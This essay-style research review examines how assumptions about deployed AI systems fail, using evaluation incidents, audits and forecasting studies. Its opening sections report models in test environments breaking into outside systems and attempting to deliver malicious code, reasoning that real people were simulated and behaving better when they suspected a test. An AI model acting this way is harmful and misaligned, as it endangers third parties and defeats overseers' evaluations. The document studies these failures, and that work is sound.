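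A larger problem is that a replica is itself a simulation. In every harmful run, the model had written that the systems or the people it dealt with were fake, and it was correct. This doesn't favour July's explanation, because both accounts predict it: a model looking for a justification would write the same thing. Anthropic also expects its rates to be too high, because the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

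Järviniemi and colleagues ran a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, with 200 to 500 runs per model. They counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, which is a narrower measure.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
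| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 stands out on both tests, but only AISI's figures suggest that the newer Claude models have almost stopped doing this. The models also don't improve steadily from one generation to the next. On Anthropic's test, the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than both newer models in the table. Opus 5 also behaved inconsistently when Anthropic replayed the original incidents with other models. It declined every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but nearly always went ahead at the point where the research model had started on its neighbours.

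XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations also interpret the improvement since Mythos 5 differently. AISI found that newer Claude models suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not behave well elsewhere, so AISI could not confidently attribute the improvement to better training.

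Anthropic has some experimental evidence for its view that training is responsible for at least part of the improvement. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and added training tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly to blame for laziness. But this experiment also measured the bias in simulated scenarios, so it can't rule out AISI's explanation, and both explanations could be true.

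### What remains of the July account

Anthropic has withdrawn its claim about what the models believed. It wrote in September that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the incidents exposed misalignment that its pre-release checks had missed, and no longer treats them as mainly operational failures.

The operational part of the account still stands. Anthropic still believes that isolating the test machines would have prevented all the incidents, since the models could not then have reached anyone outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and calls the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations "rather than four independent model failures". This is sound as a guide to prevention, because one supplier's fault lay behind every case. But the tests on Mythos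 5 contradict the article's other claim, that the environment accidentally gave the model false information "and the model believed it". AISI's incident is further evidence against that claim, because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated even though AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

The new account also has gaps. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", mainly because the models' answers contained 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep one. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than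 less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The institute suspects that training favoured whatever reasoning let a model finish its task, but calls its evidence for this relatively indirect.

In October Anthropic also assessed AISI's incident and judged the model's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). So far the detailed tests have come from the two organisations whose evaluations went wrong. Both have arranged for METR to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement, announced in September, was for an initial eight weeks, but METR appears not to have published any findings by early December. METR did publish a different review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of an August company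 report using only the report itself. The reviewers had no transcripts to rerun, so their review can't confirm or contradict either explanation.

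## How often assumptions fail, and why published cases cannot settle it

In most of the cases so far, somebody tested an assumption and found it wrong, as Anthropic did with its first explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour. Published cases can't show how often researchers' mental models of deployed systems are wrong, because an engineer who checks a setting and finds it correct seldom writes a paper about it. The base rate would be more useful. It is the share of all assumptions of a given kind that are wrong, including unreported ones. No published study seems to have measured it for deployed AI systems.

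### Four counts of different things

Four of the cases include counts that look like error rates:

| What researchers examined | Result | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs on commercial cars | 28 of 30 had no effect | 93% | Combinations of attack, sign and car |
| Prompt caches | 7 of 17 shared among all customers | 41% | Providers |
| Open models as served | 11 of 31 differed from the released weights | 35% | Endpoints |
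| Anthropic's hacking tests | 6 of 141,006 broke into an outside system | 0.004% | Evaluation runs |

The four percentages average about 42%. Adding up the counts gives 52 out of 141,084, or 0.04%. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ by a factor of more than 1,000 because each row counts something different.

The 28 harmless signs count as one error, the assumption that results on academic detectors carry over to cars. Someone who trusted the published average success rate of 51.6% would have expected 14 or 15 of the 30 attacks to fail anyway. For the car tests in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used the sign-hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar detectors, because these seemed the most likely to fool a real car. A random selection of published attacks would probably have done even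 worse.

The count for the hacking tests is far too low to be an error rate because it includes only the runs in which Anthropic's mistake about the internet connection led to a break-in. The number of runs with an open connection would be closer to an error rate, but it would still count one misconfiguration many times.

The failure rate depends on whether providers or combinations of provider and model are counted. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* covers 22 combinations, because some companies offered both a chat model and an embedding model. Seven providers had shared caches, which is 41% of providers but 32% of combinations. The rate also depends on whose assumption is counted. Customers who assumed isolation were wrong at seven providers, but those who relied only on the documentation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models were right both times.

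Seven of the 11 failures were at endpoints run by Perplexity or Amazon. One decision at a company can affect every model it serves, so these failures may not be independent. A difference from the original weights also doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken, since a customer may already know that the provider compresses its models.

Finally, an average would treat errors in different directions as the same kind of mistake. The cars were mostly safer than the research implied, the seven providers were less safe than their customers assumed, and nobody established whether the altered endpoints were more or less safe.

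### Comparing threat models with many systems at once

A study can get closer to a base rate by starting from a large group of systems or papers instead of a surprising result. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They asked what outsiders could access in those systems and compared the answers with the access attackers have in published research. The comparison covered six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, altered inputs, copying a model, and two ways of extracting information about the model's training data.

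All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems, but the papers often assumed attackers had more access than real systems give them. For instance, many attacks with altered inputs require the attacker to see the model's weights. Only 4.1% of respondents had a system that let outsiders see the weights, whereas 34.6% had one that an attacker could target without seeing them.

Some attacks need many queries (inputs sent to the model). The table compares the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that respondents let outsiders send. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

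| Queries | Papers on altered inputs | Papers on copying a model | Respondents' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Researchers concentrated on the middle of the range, while real systems tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. The mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works on every system with a higher limit or none. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that an attack needing at least 100 queries could apply to 28.8% of the systems, so the typical paper described a sizeable minority of them.

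They found a similar gap for poisoning. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. The survey measured how much of each system's data came from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents were in the 10% to 30% range. More respondents used no public data (30.3%) or less than 10% (20.4%). However, Souly and colleagues later found that simple backdoors in language models depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so comparing percentages may exaggerate how difficult those attacks are.

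The survey's biggest limitation is that it recorded what practitioners believed about their systems, and nobody tested whether they were right. Respondents described the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real threat may be greater. If a similar survey had asked Anthropic's staff in June 2026 whether their sealed test machines could reach the internet, they would have said no in good faith. The study therefore compares researchers' mental models with those of practitioners, who know their own systems much better than researchers do.

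### Reviews of published security research

Other researchers have counted questionable assumptions in papers. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over ten years. The papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malicious software. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements.

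Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory-only evaluation without discussing its practical limits. More than half also had an inappropriate threat model, by which the reviewers meant that the paper ignored attacks on the machine learning itself. Grosse and colleagues had criticised threat models for assuming attackers who were too powerful, so the two studies found errors in both directions.

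The reviewers also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their view, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the 30 papers. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and 92% agreed that laboratory-only evaluation was frequent in the field. So the findings don't rest entirely on strict outside reviewers, although authors who felt the criticism was unfair may have been less likely to reply.

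*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar review for language models. It covers all 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that met its criteria at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. This gives a clearer denominator than the 30 papers in the older review, which Arp and colleagues picked as representative examples.

A review that checked papers for nine pitfalls found at least one in every paper. The most common was model ambiguity, in which a paper gives too little detail to identify the exact model. It was fully present in 73.6% of the papers, and none of them discussed it. In 47.2%, the researchers at least partly extended findings from one model to others they hadn't tested. Overall, papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

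Evertz and colleagues also measured how much resistance to attack can vary between versions of a model that share a name. They gave models a secret to protect, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked it in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Two downloadable versions of CodeLlama, both compressed to four bits, leaked it in 15.5% and 58.2%, although the uncompressed versions from the same two sources had similar rates (18.2% and 19.4%). An eight-bit version of Llama 3.1 leaked the secret about half as often as the original. How a model is compressed can therefore greatly raise or lower its resistance to attack. These results provide some of the evidence missing from the comparisons of endpoints, which measured quality and not safety.

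The finding that every paper had at least one pitfall is less dramatic than it sounds, because each paper was checked for nine. On average, about 20% of the nine were fully present in papers on the security and safety of language models. If each pitfall had an independent 20% chance of occurring, 87% of papers would contain at least one.

A paper can also contain a pitfall and still reach a correct conclusion. One that omits the model's version, for example, may be correct but hard to check. Neither review reran all the studies to see how many results would change, though both gave examples in which a pitfall made a large difference. Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when those also came from Google's store. The detector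 had partly learned to recognise the store, and a link to Google's store was among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

The two reviews therefore show that researchers often leave assumptions unchecked. They don't measure what share of those assumptions are false, which could be much lower.

### Experts who predicted results in advance

Another way to measure mental models is to ask experts to predict an experiment's result before they see it. This avoids hindsight bias, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

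One example is emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, whose team reported the effect, describes how a model they trained to write code with undisclosed security flaws began to deceive people and give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Before revealing this, the team ran what Evans calls "a little survey", and the people they asked did not expect the result.

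The survey is good evidence that this result was surprising but weak evidence of how often experts are surprised, because researchers are more likely to run such a survey when they have a surprising result to ask about. The result also depended on details that a forecaster could hardly have known. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers found that this was largely due to differences in answer length. When they evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

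Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for making a model reason better, had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and decided each of 45 pairs by majority vote. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as tossing a coin. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the score to 60%, but these experts were chosen by their results on the same 45 pairs, so some of them may just have been lucky.

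The experts seem to have had little shared view of the field, mistaken or otherwise. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people each tossing a coin would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time.

A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% right. Without this training, leading models did no better than chance. The trained model beat the experts by seven pairs out of 45. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The trained model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so these 45 were harder than average. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, less than most researchers would spend thinking about a project of their own. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes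 a larger collection of 11,488 pairs for training models, which could also be used to test more experts.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts with a measured result. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers forecast that the tools would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts, paid for accurate forecasts, predicted larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine learning experts. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

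The programmers' estimates of how long each task would take were fairly informative, correlating at about 0.6 with the actual times. But the programmers were wrong about the effect of AI, and using the tools did not correct their error. After the study they still thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The error was large, but it concerned only one result. All 88 outside experts were forecasting that same result, so their forecasts are closer to one failed assumption than to 88. The tools also dated from early 2025, and much better ones have since replaced them.

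In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for ten of the original programmers, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For 47 new programmers, it estimated a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR considers both estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

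People's own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap between what people believed and what the trial measured. This suggests that a well-known failed prediction can make people more cautious, though it doesn't prove that their estimates are more accurate.

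All these studies asked people to predict the results of experiments, which nobody knew yet or only the experimenters knew. Assumptions about infrastructure often concern facts that somebody at the company could look up, such as whether a provider shares its cache or whether a test machine can reach the internet. An expert who is poor at predicting which of two research ideas will work might still be right about nearly every server, and one who predicts experiments well may never think to ask about the servers. The 48.9% therefore cannot be used as the missing base rate.

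### How selection changes the apparent error rate

METR's update is an example of a selection effect, a distortion caused by some results being more likely to be looked for or published than others. Programmers held back the tasks that would have shown the greatest benefit from AI. The results missing from published cases are mostly uneventful ones.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that researchers rely on 1,000 assumptions, of which 5% are wrong. Suppose also that 80% of the wrong ones lead to a publication, because they make a good story, but only 2% of the right ones do. Readers would then see:

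- 40 published cases of a wrong assumption (80% of 50)
- 19 published cases of a correct one (2% of 950)

About 68% of the 59 published cases show an error. A reader who assumed these cases were typical would overestimate the error rate by a factor of more than 13.

In general, if w is the share of assumptions that are wrong, and a and b are the chances that a wrong and a right one get published, then

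share of published cases showing an error = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

A reader can observe only the left-hand side. Without knowing a and b, it is impossible to work back to w. If wrong assumptions always have an 80% chance of publication, the same 68% could come from very different error rates:

| Chance that a correct assumption is published | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 40% | 51% |
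| 80% | 68% |

More published cases would not show how often assumptions fail. With ten times as many assumptions and the same chances of publication, there would be 590 published cases, and 68% of them would still show an error.

Academics are probably more likely than companies to publish the errors they find. An academic who finds that a well-known assumption is false can write a paper about it, but a company that finds its own systems less safe than it believed has reasons to say nothing. Google, for example, did not announce Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked about them. Published cases may therefore include too few of the errors companies find in their own systems, even if they include too many of those academics find in other people's.

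Selection also happens before publication, when people choose which assumptions to test. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed a break-in. If people mostly test assumptions they already have reason to doubt, tested assumptions will be wrong more often than the rest, even if every result is published.

Academic publishing may favour some kinds of error over others. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers are stricter with papers that propose a defence than with those that propose an attack. A defence has to withstand every attack a reviewer can think of, while an attack may rely on access that few outsiders would have. Their main example is a 2023 paper on hiding improper access to hospital records. In that paper, the attacker is a doctor or nurse who can inspect the hospital's detection software and knows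 at least 30% of a week's access requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor with a typical number of patients would see about 140 requests.

If Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues are right, journals and conferences will accumulate attacks that work on an isolated model but might fail against a whole system, as most of the altered signs did on cars. Readers would then overestimate those threats until someone tested them. But the argument is based largely on a close reading of one paper, which they consider typical, and they did not compare acceptance rates for attacks and defences. There is also good reason to be strict with defences, since later attacks have broken many that looked sound.

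### What would give a real base rate

To measure how often assumptions fail, the engineers who run a system would have to write down the assumptions they rely on before an audit, along with how confident they are in each. For example, they might write that a particular test machine has no route to the internet. An auditor would then test all the assumptions, or a random sample, and publish every result, including those that confirmed an assumption or were inconclusive.

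Random sampling matters because an auditor who picks the most doubtful entries will overestimate the error rate. The confidence levels would show whether the engineers know which of their assumptions are likely to be wrong. If 15% of the assumptions they were 95% sure of turned out to be false, they would be overconfident, even if their overall error rate was low. The auditor would also have to show that each test could have detected an error. Otherwise, a result like the one for DeepSeek, where the test missed caching that the company had announced, would count as a confirmation.

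The record would need to be fairly long. If an auditor tested 100 assumptions and found five errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take more than 400 tests. A single company could run that many over a few years, but its result would not necessarily apply to others. Companies that share a supplier would also need to avoid counting the same error several times, a mistake four developers might have made with Irregular's test environments.

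Parts of this already exist. Becker and colleagues collected their forecasts before the results were known. Sun and colleagues chose which models to test for shared caches before testing any, and reported the inconclusive results separately. Cloudflare probably came closest to registering a prediction about infrastructure, because it published its reasoning about Heartbleed before anyone had solved its challenge. But that was one prediction, on a question the company had already found worth investigating.

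Even a complete record would miss some of the most important errors, because people can only write down the assumptions they know they are making. Cloudflare's engineers, for instance, would probably not have listed their belief that the private key existed in only one place. An auditor could count these errors separately but could not calculate how often unstated assumptions fail, because nobody knows how many of them were right.

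## When to reason and when to test the system

A mental model of a deployed system contains more assumptions than anyone has time to check, so researchers have to decide which ones to test and which to settle by reasoning. Some people attribute good choices to taste, others to method. A simple calculation can help, but researchers have to guess most of the numbers it needs. They may also be unable to test a system because its owner has not agreed to it.

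### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, assumptions and experiments deserve attention. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020), the machine learning researcher John Schulman considers it even more important than technical skill. Other researchers use the term for any project decision without an obvious right answer, such as which odd result to pursue or whether an experiment would distinguish between two explanations. This broader meaning fits threat models better. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, asked the right question about Heartbleed but tried to answer it by testing a server with little traffic.

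Taste develops slowly because it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good, so a researcher gets this feedback only a few times a year. Olah suggests quicker substitutes, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watching what happens when somebody else tries an idea you had. He admits that this feedback is less reliable. He also quotes Christian Szegedy, another researcher, who blames most of his errors on listening to mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice now.

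Nobody in these accounts measured whether the exercises work. Olah thinks they helped him and a few people he mentored. When Wen and colleagues asked experts to pick the better of two research ideas, the experts did no better than chance, though that tests only one part of taste. Assumptions about infrastructure should be easier to learn from, because an engineer who guesses that a machine has no internet connection can often check within minutes.

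### Doing the most informative step first

People tend to start a project with the parts they already know how to do. If a harder part turns out to be impossible, they have wasted the earlier work. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per hour. When every step has to succeed, that means starting with steps that are likely to fail and quick to try.

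He works through an example with two steps. The easy one takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, and the hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy step saves 24 minutes on average (10% of 240), because the researcher can skip the hard step if the easy one fails. Starting with the hard step saves only 18 minutes on average (60% of 30), so the easy step should come first.

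This calculation assumes that a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a step. If it is equally likely to become apparent at any moment, the researcher should compare failure rates instead:

failure rate = ln(1 / chance of success) / time needed

The rates are 0.21 per hour for the easy step and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard step now narrowly comes first. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong, but the order hardly matters when the rates are this close. The order matters more in another of his examples, where a 12-hour task has a 90% chance of success and a two-hour task has a 65% chance. Starting with the short task saves 4.2 hours on average, compared with 12 minutes for starting with the long one.

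A researcher can often learn whether a step is feasible without completing it. Steinhardt suggests inspecting a few thousand examples before preparing a whole dataset, and running simulations to check whether a statement is true before trying to prove it. He also tries to find out why an idea failed, since one failed attempt rules out only one version of the idea. Some researchers who had been sceptical of altered traffic signs learned this in 2017, when they fooled detectors that another group's signs had failed to fool.

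His main evidence is his own record. After more than a year of little progress, he adopted this approach and finished a project every four months on average, but he had changed other habits too. *Exploit or Explore?* provides more systematic evidence from structural biology, where laboratories had to divide their resources among more than 300,000 projects to work out the shapes of molecules. In simulations, laboratories that didn't explore produced substantially less and received fewer citations. This supports spending resources on gathering information in general, but it gives little guidance on how much effort a safety researcher should spend checking a server.

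### Looking for ways a system could fail

Engineers mostly think about how to make things work, but Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, argues that security also requires thinking about how to make them fail. A friend of his was surprised that an ant farm company sent live ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that it would send them to any address a customer wrote on the card. He also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then wondered whether a thief could do the same. She could question the dealership's security without stealing a car. Schneier writes that you need not exploit the weaknesses you find, but it is important to notice them and question the security.

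Steinhardt and Schneier both want people to look for flaws in a plan early, but they treat probability differently. The steps in Steinhardt's plans fail at a rate that nobody is trying to increase. If one setting in 1,000 is unsafe, a user who picks at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing it, but an attacker who can try all 1,000 will find it. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* argues that the same thing can happen without a human adversary, because anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can reach states the designer failed to imagine. The AI models that left their test environments while trying to complete an exercise are an example.

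The two also differ over when to stop looking. Steinhardt's researcher starts carrying out the plan once each part looks feasible, but Schneier gives no stopping point. One reader of his essay objected that constantly watching for every threat would make life unbearable. Another pointed out that accidents are often far more common than deliberate misuse, so an engineer's advice can be more useful than a security expert's. Several readers insisted that good engineers think about failure anyway.

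Schneier offers anecdotes for his view, and the cases in this field give it mixed support. Thinking like an attacker would have helped the companies whose customers shared a prompt cache. But it also led to the altered traffic signs, most of which had no effect on real cars. Thinking this way helps people identify possible threats, but someone still has to find out which ones matter.

Sometimes it is better to remove a weakness without first reasoning through its consequences or testing the system. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy, describes companies that sent automated emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered it and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military sites in Iraq. An engineer who could not have predicted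 this could still have avoided it by refusing to use a domain that belonged to somebody else. Irregular created a similar weakness when it invented a company name for its hacking exercise that matched a real website. Cloudflare took the precautionary approach when it began replacing certificates before it knew whether attackers could steal keys.

### What a test is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before acting on it the value of information. A simple rule is to run a test if

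chance of error × chance that the test detects it × loss avoided > cost of the test.

Suppose acting on a false assumption would cause a loss of 100, and a test that costs 5 would detect the error 80% of the time. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the expected benefit of the test is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, so the test is worth running. If the chance is 5%, the expected benefit is 4, which is less than the test costs. The break-even point is a 6.25% chance that the assumption is false.

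A test that takes little effort can be worthwhile even when the researcher is almost certain. If the test in this example cost 0.1 instead of 5, it would be worth running at any chance of error above one in 800. Trying to reach an outside address from a supposedly sealed machine takes about that little effort, so an engineer's confidence that the machine is sealed is a poor reason to skip the attempt.

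But a thorough test can be nearly useless. Cloudflare's engineers had little chance of detecting the error on their quiet server, however long they searched. They didn't know this, and would presumably have entered a high figure into the formula.

The rule's main weakness is that the researcher estimates the chances of error and detection from the same mental model that contains the assumption, and no published base rate exists to correct those estimates. It is easier to calculate the break-even chance of error and then judge whether the true chance might be higher. In the example, a researcher who thinks the chance is between 15% and 40% should run the test and does not need a more exact figure.

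The rule can also show when to stop testing. Suppose the chance of error is 20% and the system passes the test. Of every 100 such systems, the test would pass the 80 sound ones and 4 of the 20 with errors, so the chance that an error remains is 4 in 84, or about 4.8%. A second test of the same kind would then have an expected benefit of at most 3.8, less than its cost of 5. The benefit would probably be even smaller, because the second test is likely to miss an error for the same reason the first did.

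The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test also reports an error in 10% of sound systems, and that each false alarm costs 20 to deal with. At a 20% chance of error, false alarms add 1.6 to the expected cost, and the test is still clearly worthwhile. At 7%, the expected benefit is 5.6, which would justify a test costing 5 if there were no false alarms, but they raise the full cost to about 6.9, so the test is no longer worthwhile. A false alarm can do much more harm if the researcher publicly accuses a company, which is why Gu and colleagues set such a strict threshold before reporting that a provider shared its cache.

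The rule also leaves out harm to other people unless the researcher counts their losses. Even counting all of them doesn't settle whether the researcher has any right to impose those losses. And because the rule uses averages, it treats a 1% chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 1, although a company might survive losing 1 but not 100.

### A privacy proof and a faulty program

A mathematical proof looks like the best possible reason not to test. Differential privacy, for example, comes with a proof that the result of a computation reveals very little about whether any one person's record was in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) measures how much it can reveal, and a smaller value means more privacy. A second number, delta (δ), is a very small allowance for exceptions. If an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was used, the guarantee limits how well any method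 can do:

(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ≤ e^ε

Training programs achieve this by limiting how much each example can influence the model and adding random noise in proportion to that limit.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the official code for Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21, which beat the previous best result by a factor of 30. At that ε, an attacker's correct identifications could be at most about 1.23 times as frequent as false ones, ignoring the tiny allowance for δ.

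The researchers trained 100,000 models on the standard set of digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled picture. They used how badly each model did on that picture to guess whether the model had been trained on it. They guessed yes for 4,922 of the models that had been and 174 of those that had not. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, the true ratio between these two rates was at least 16, which puts ε above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

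The fault was in the program, which divided the noise by the number of examples processed together, although an earlier step had already accounted for that number. The program handled 4,096 examples at a time, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. The developers accepted the finding and began adding more noise, which makes the models considerably less accurate. At least some of the method's apparent advantage had therefore come from the error, and a result 30 times better than anyone else's was itself a reason to suspect one.

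The proof applied to every possible dataset, but only to the algorithm as written on paper. The audit tested the program that people would run, using only one extra picture and one way of guessing. An audit like this can refute a privacy guarantee but can't establish one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if this picture had not exposed the problem, the privacy claim would still have been unconfirmed, because the guarantee has to hold for every picture.

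The experiment could also have been much smaller. The researchers estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which would take about eight hours on one GPU. That excludes the search for a suitable picture, which involved training 26,000 models and would take over 200 hours at the same speed. But they also describe a check that doesn't require this search, which compares the size of an actual update to the model with the largest size that the claimed limit allows. The faulty program fails this check.

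Auditing only a program's results can show that something is wrong but not where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) checked the values inside programs instead. They ran each program twice, on datasets that differed in a single record, and replayed the same random results in both runs. If a value that should not depend on the data changed, private information had leaked into it. They examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations.

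Their summary lists 21 programs from these libraries, ten of which had at least one problem. The researchers chose the programs and stopped at the first fault they found in each, so this isn't an error rate for privacy software. But it suggests the chance of error is well above the 6.25% break-even point in the earlier example. Anyone who relies on such a program without testing it would need a good reason.

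The faults also took several forms seen elsewhere. One program overestimated privacy loss, so the threat was smaller than its users would have thought. In another case, the original research code was correct, and developers apparently introduced the error when they moved the code into a shared package. Testing also prevents losses only if someone acts on the results. Someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus, a library for private training, more than two years earlier, and it remained unfixed.

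### What reasoning can do that a test cannot

A test can settle which explanation is right only if the competing explanations predict different results, and finding such a test takes thought. Training 200,000 models would have proved nothing if the researchers had not had an inequality from which to work out what to count. Horace He could check the common explanation for varying answers with a few lines of code because he had worked out that, if it were true, repeating a multiplication would give different results. Cloudflare's much longer search could not distinguish a key that was out of reach from one that the server seldom copied.

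Researchers also need to reason after a test surprises them. The audit of Backpropagation Clipping showed that the guarantee was false, but the researchers found the cause by reading the code and redoing the derivation. Without knowing the cause, the developers might have added some noise, repeated the same test and stopped when the program passed, even though it might still have failed with a different picture.

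Some questions are too dangerous to test on a real system. Carlini and colleagues poisoned only a private copy of a public dataset, and Anthropic used simulated replies when it reran its models' attacks. In both cases, the researchers had to infer from a safe experiment what would happen in the real system. That inference might be wrong, but a more realistic experiment could have harmed people.

Arithmetic can also make a test unnecessary. Researchers could see that controlling a quarter of the installations of Google's keyboard was unrealistic without attacking it. A proof can cover systems that nobody has built yet. For example, Sun and Xiao's result about shared caches applies to any provider that lets customers benefit from one another's prompts.

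### Testing a system that belongs to someone else

Cloudflare could invite the public to attack its challenge site because it owned the site and had put no customers on it. The same attack on an ordinary website would have exposed strangers' passwords. The owner's consent is therefore important, but it covers only what the owner controls. A provider can let a researcher test its servers, but it can't consent for an unrelated company that an AI agent might reach from them. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, for example, had not consented to any testing.

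Researchers who test AI services without an invitation may also break the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and replacing the lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars.

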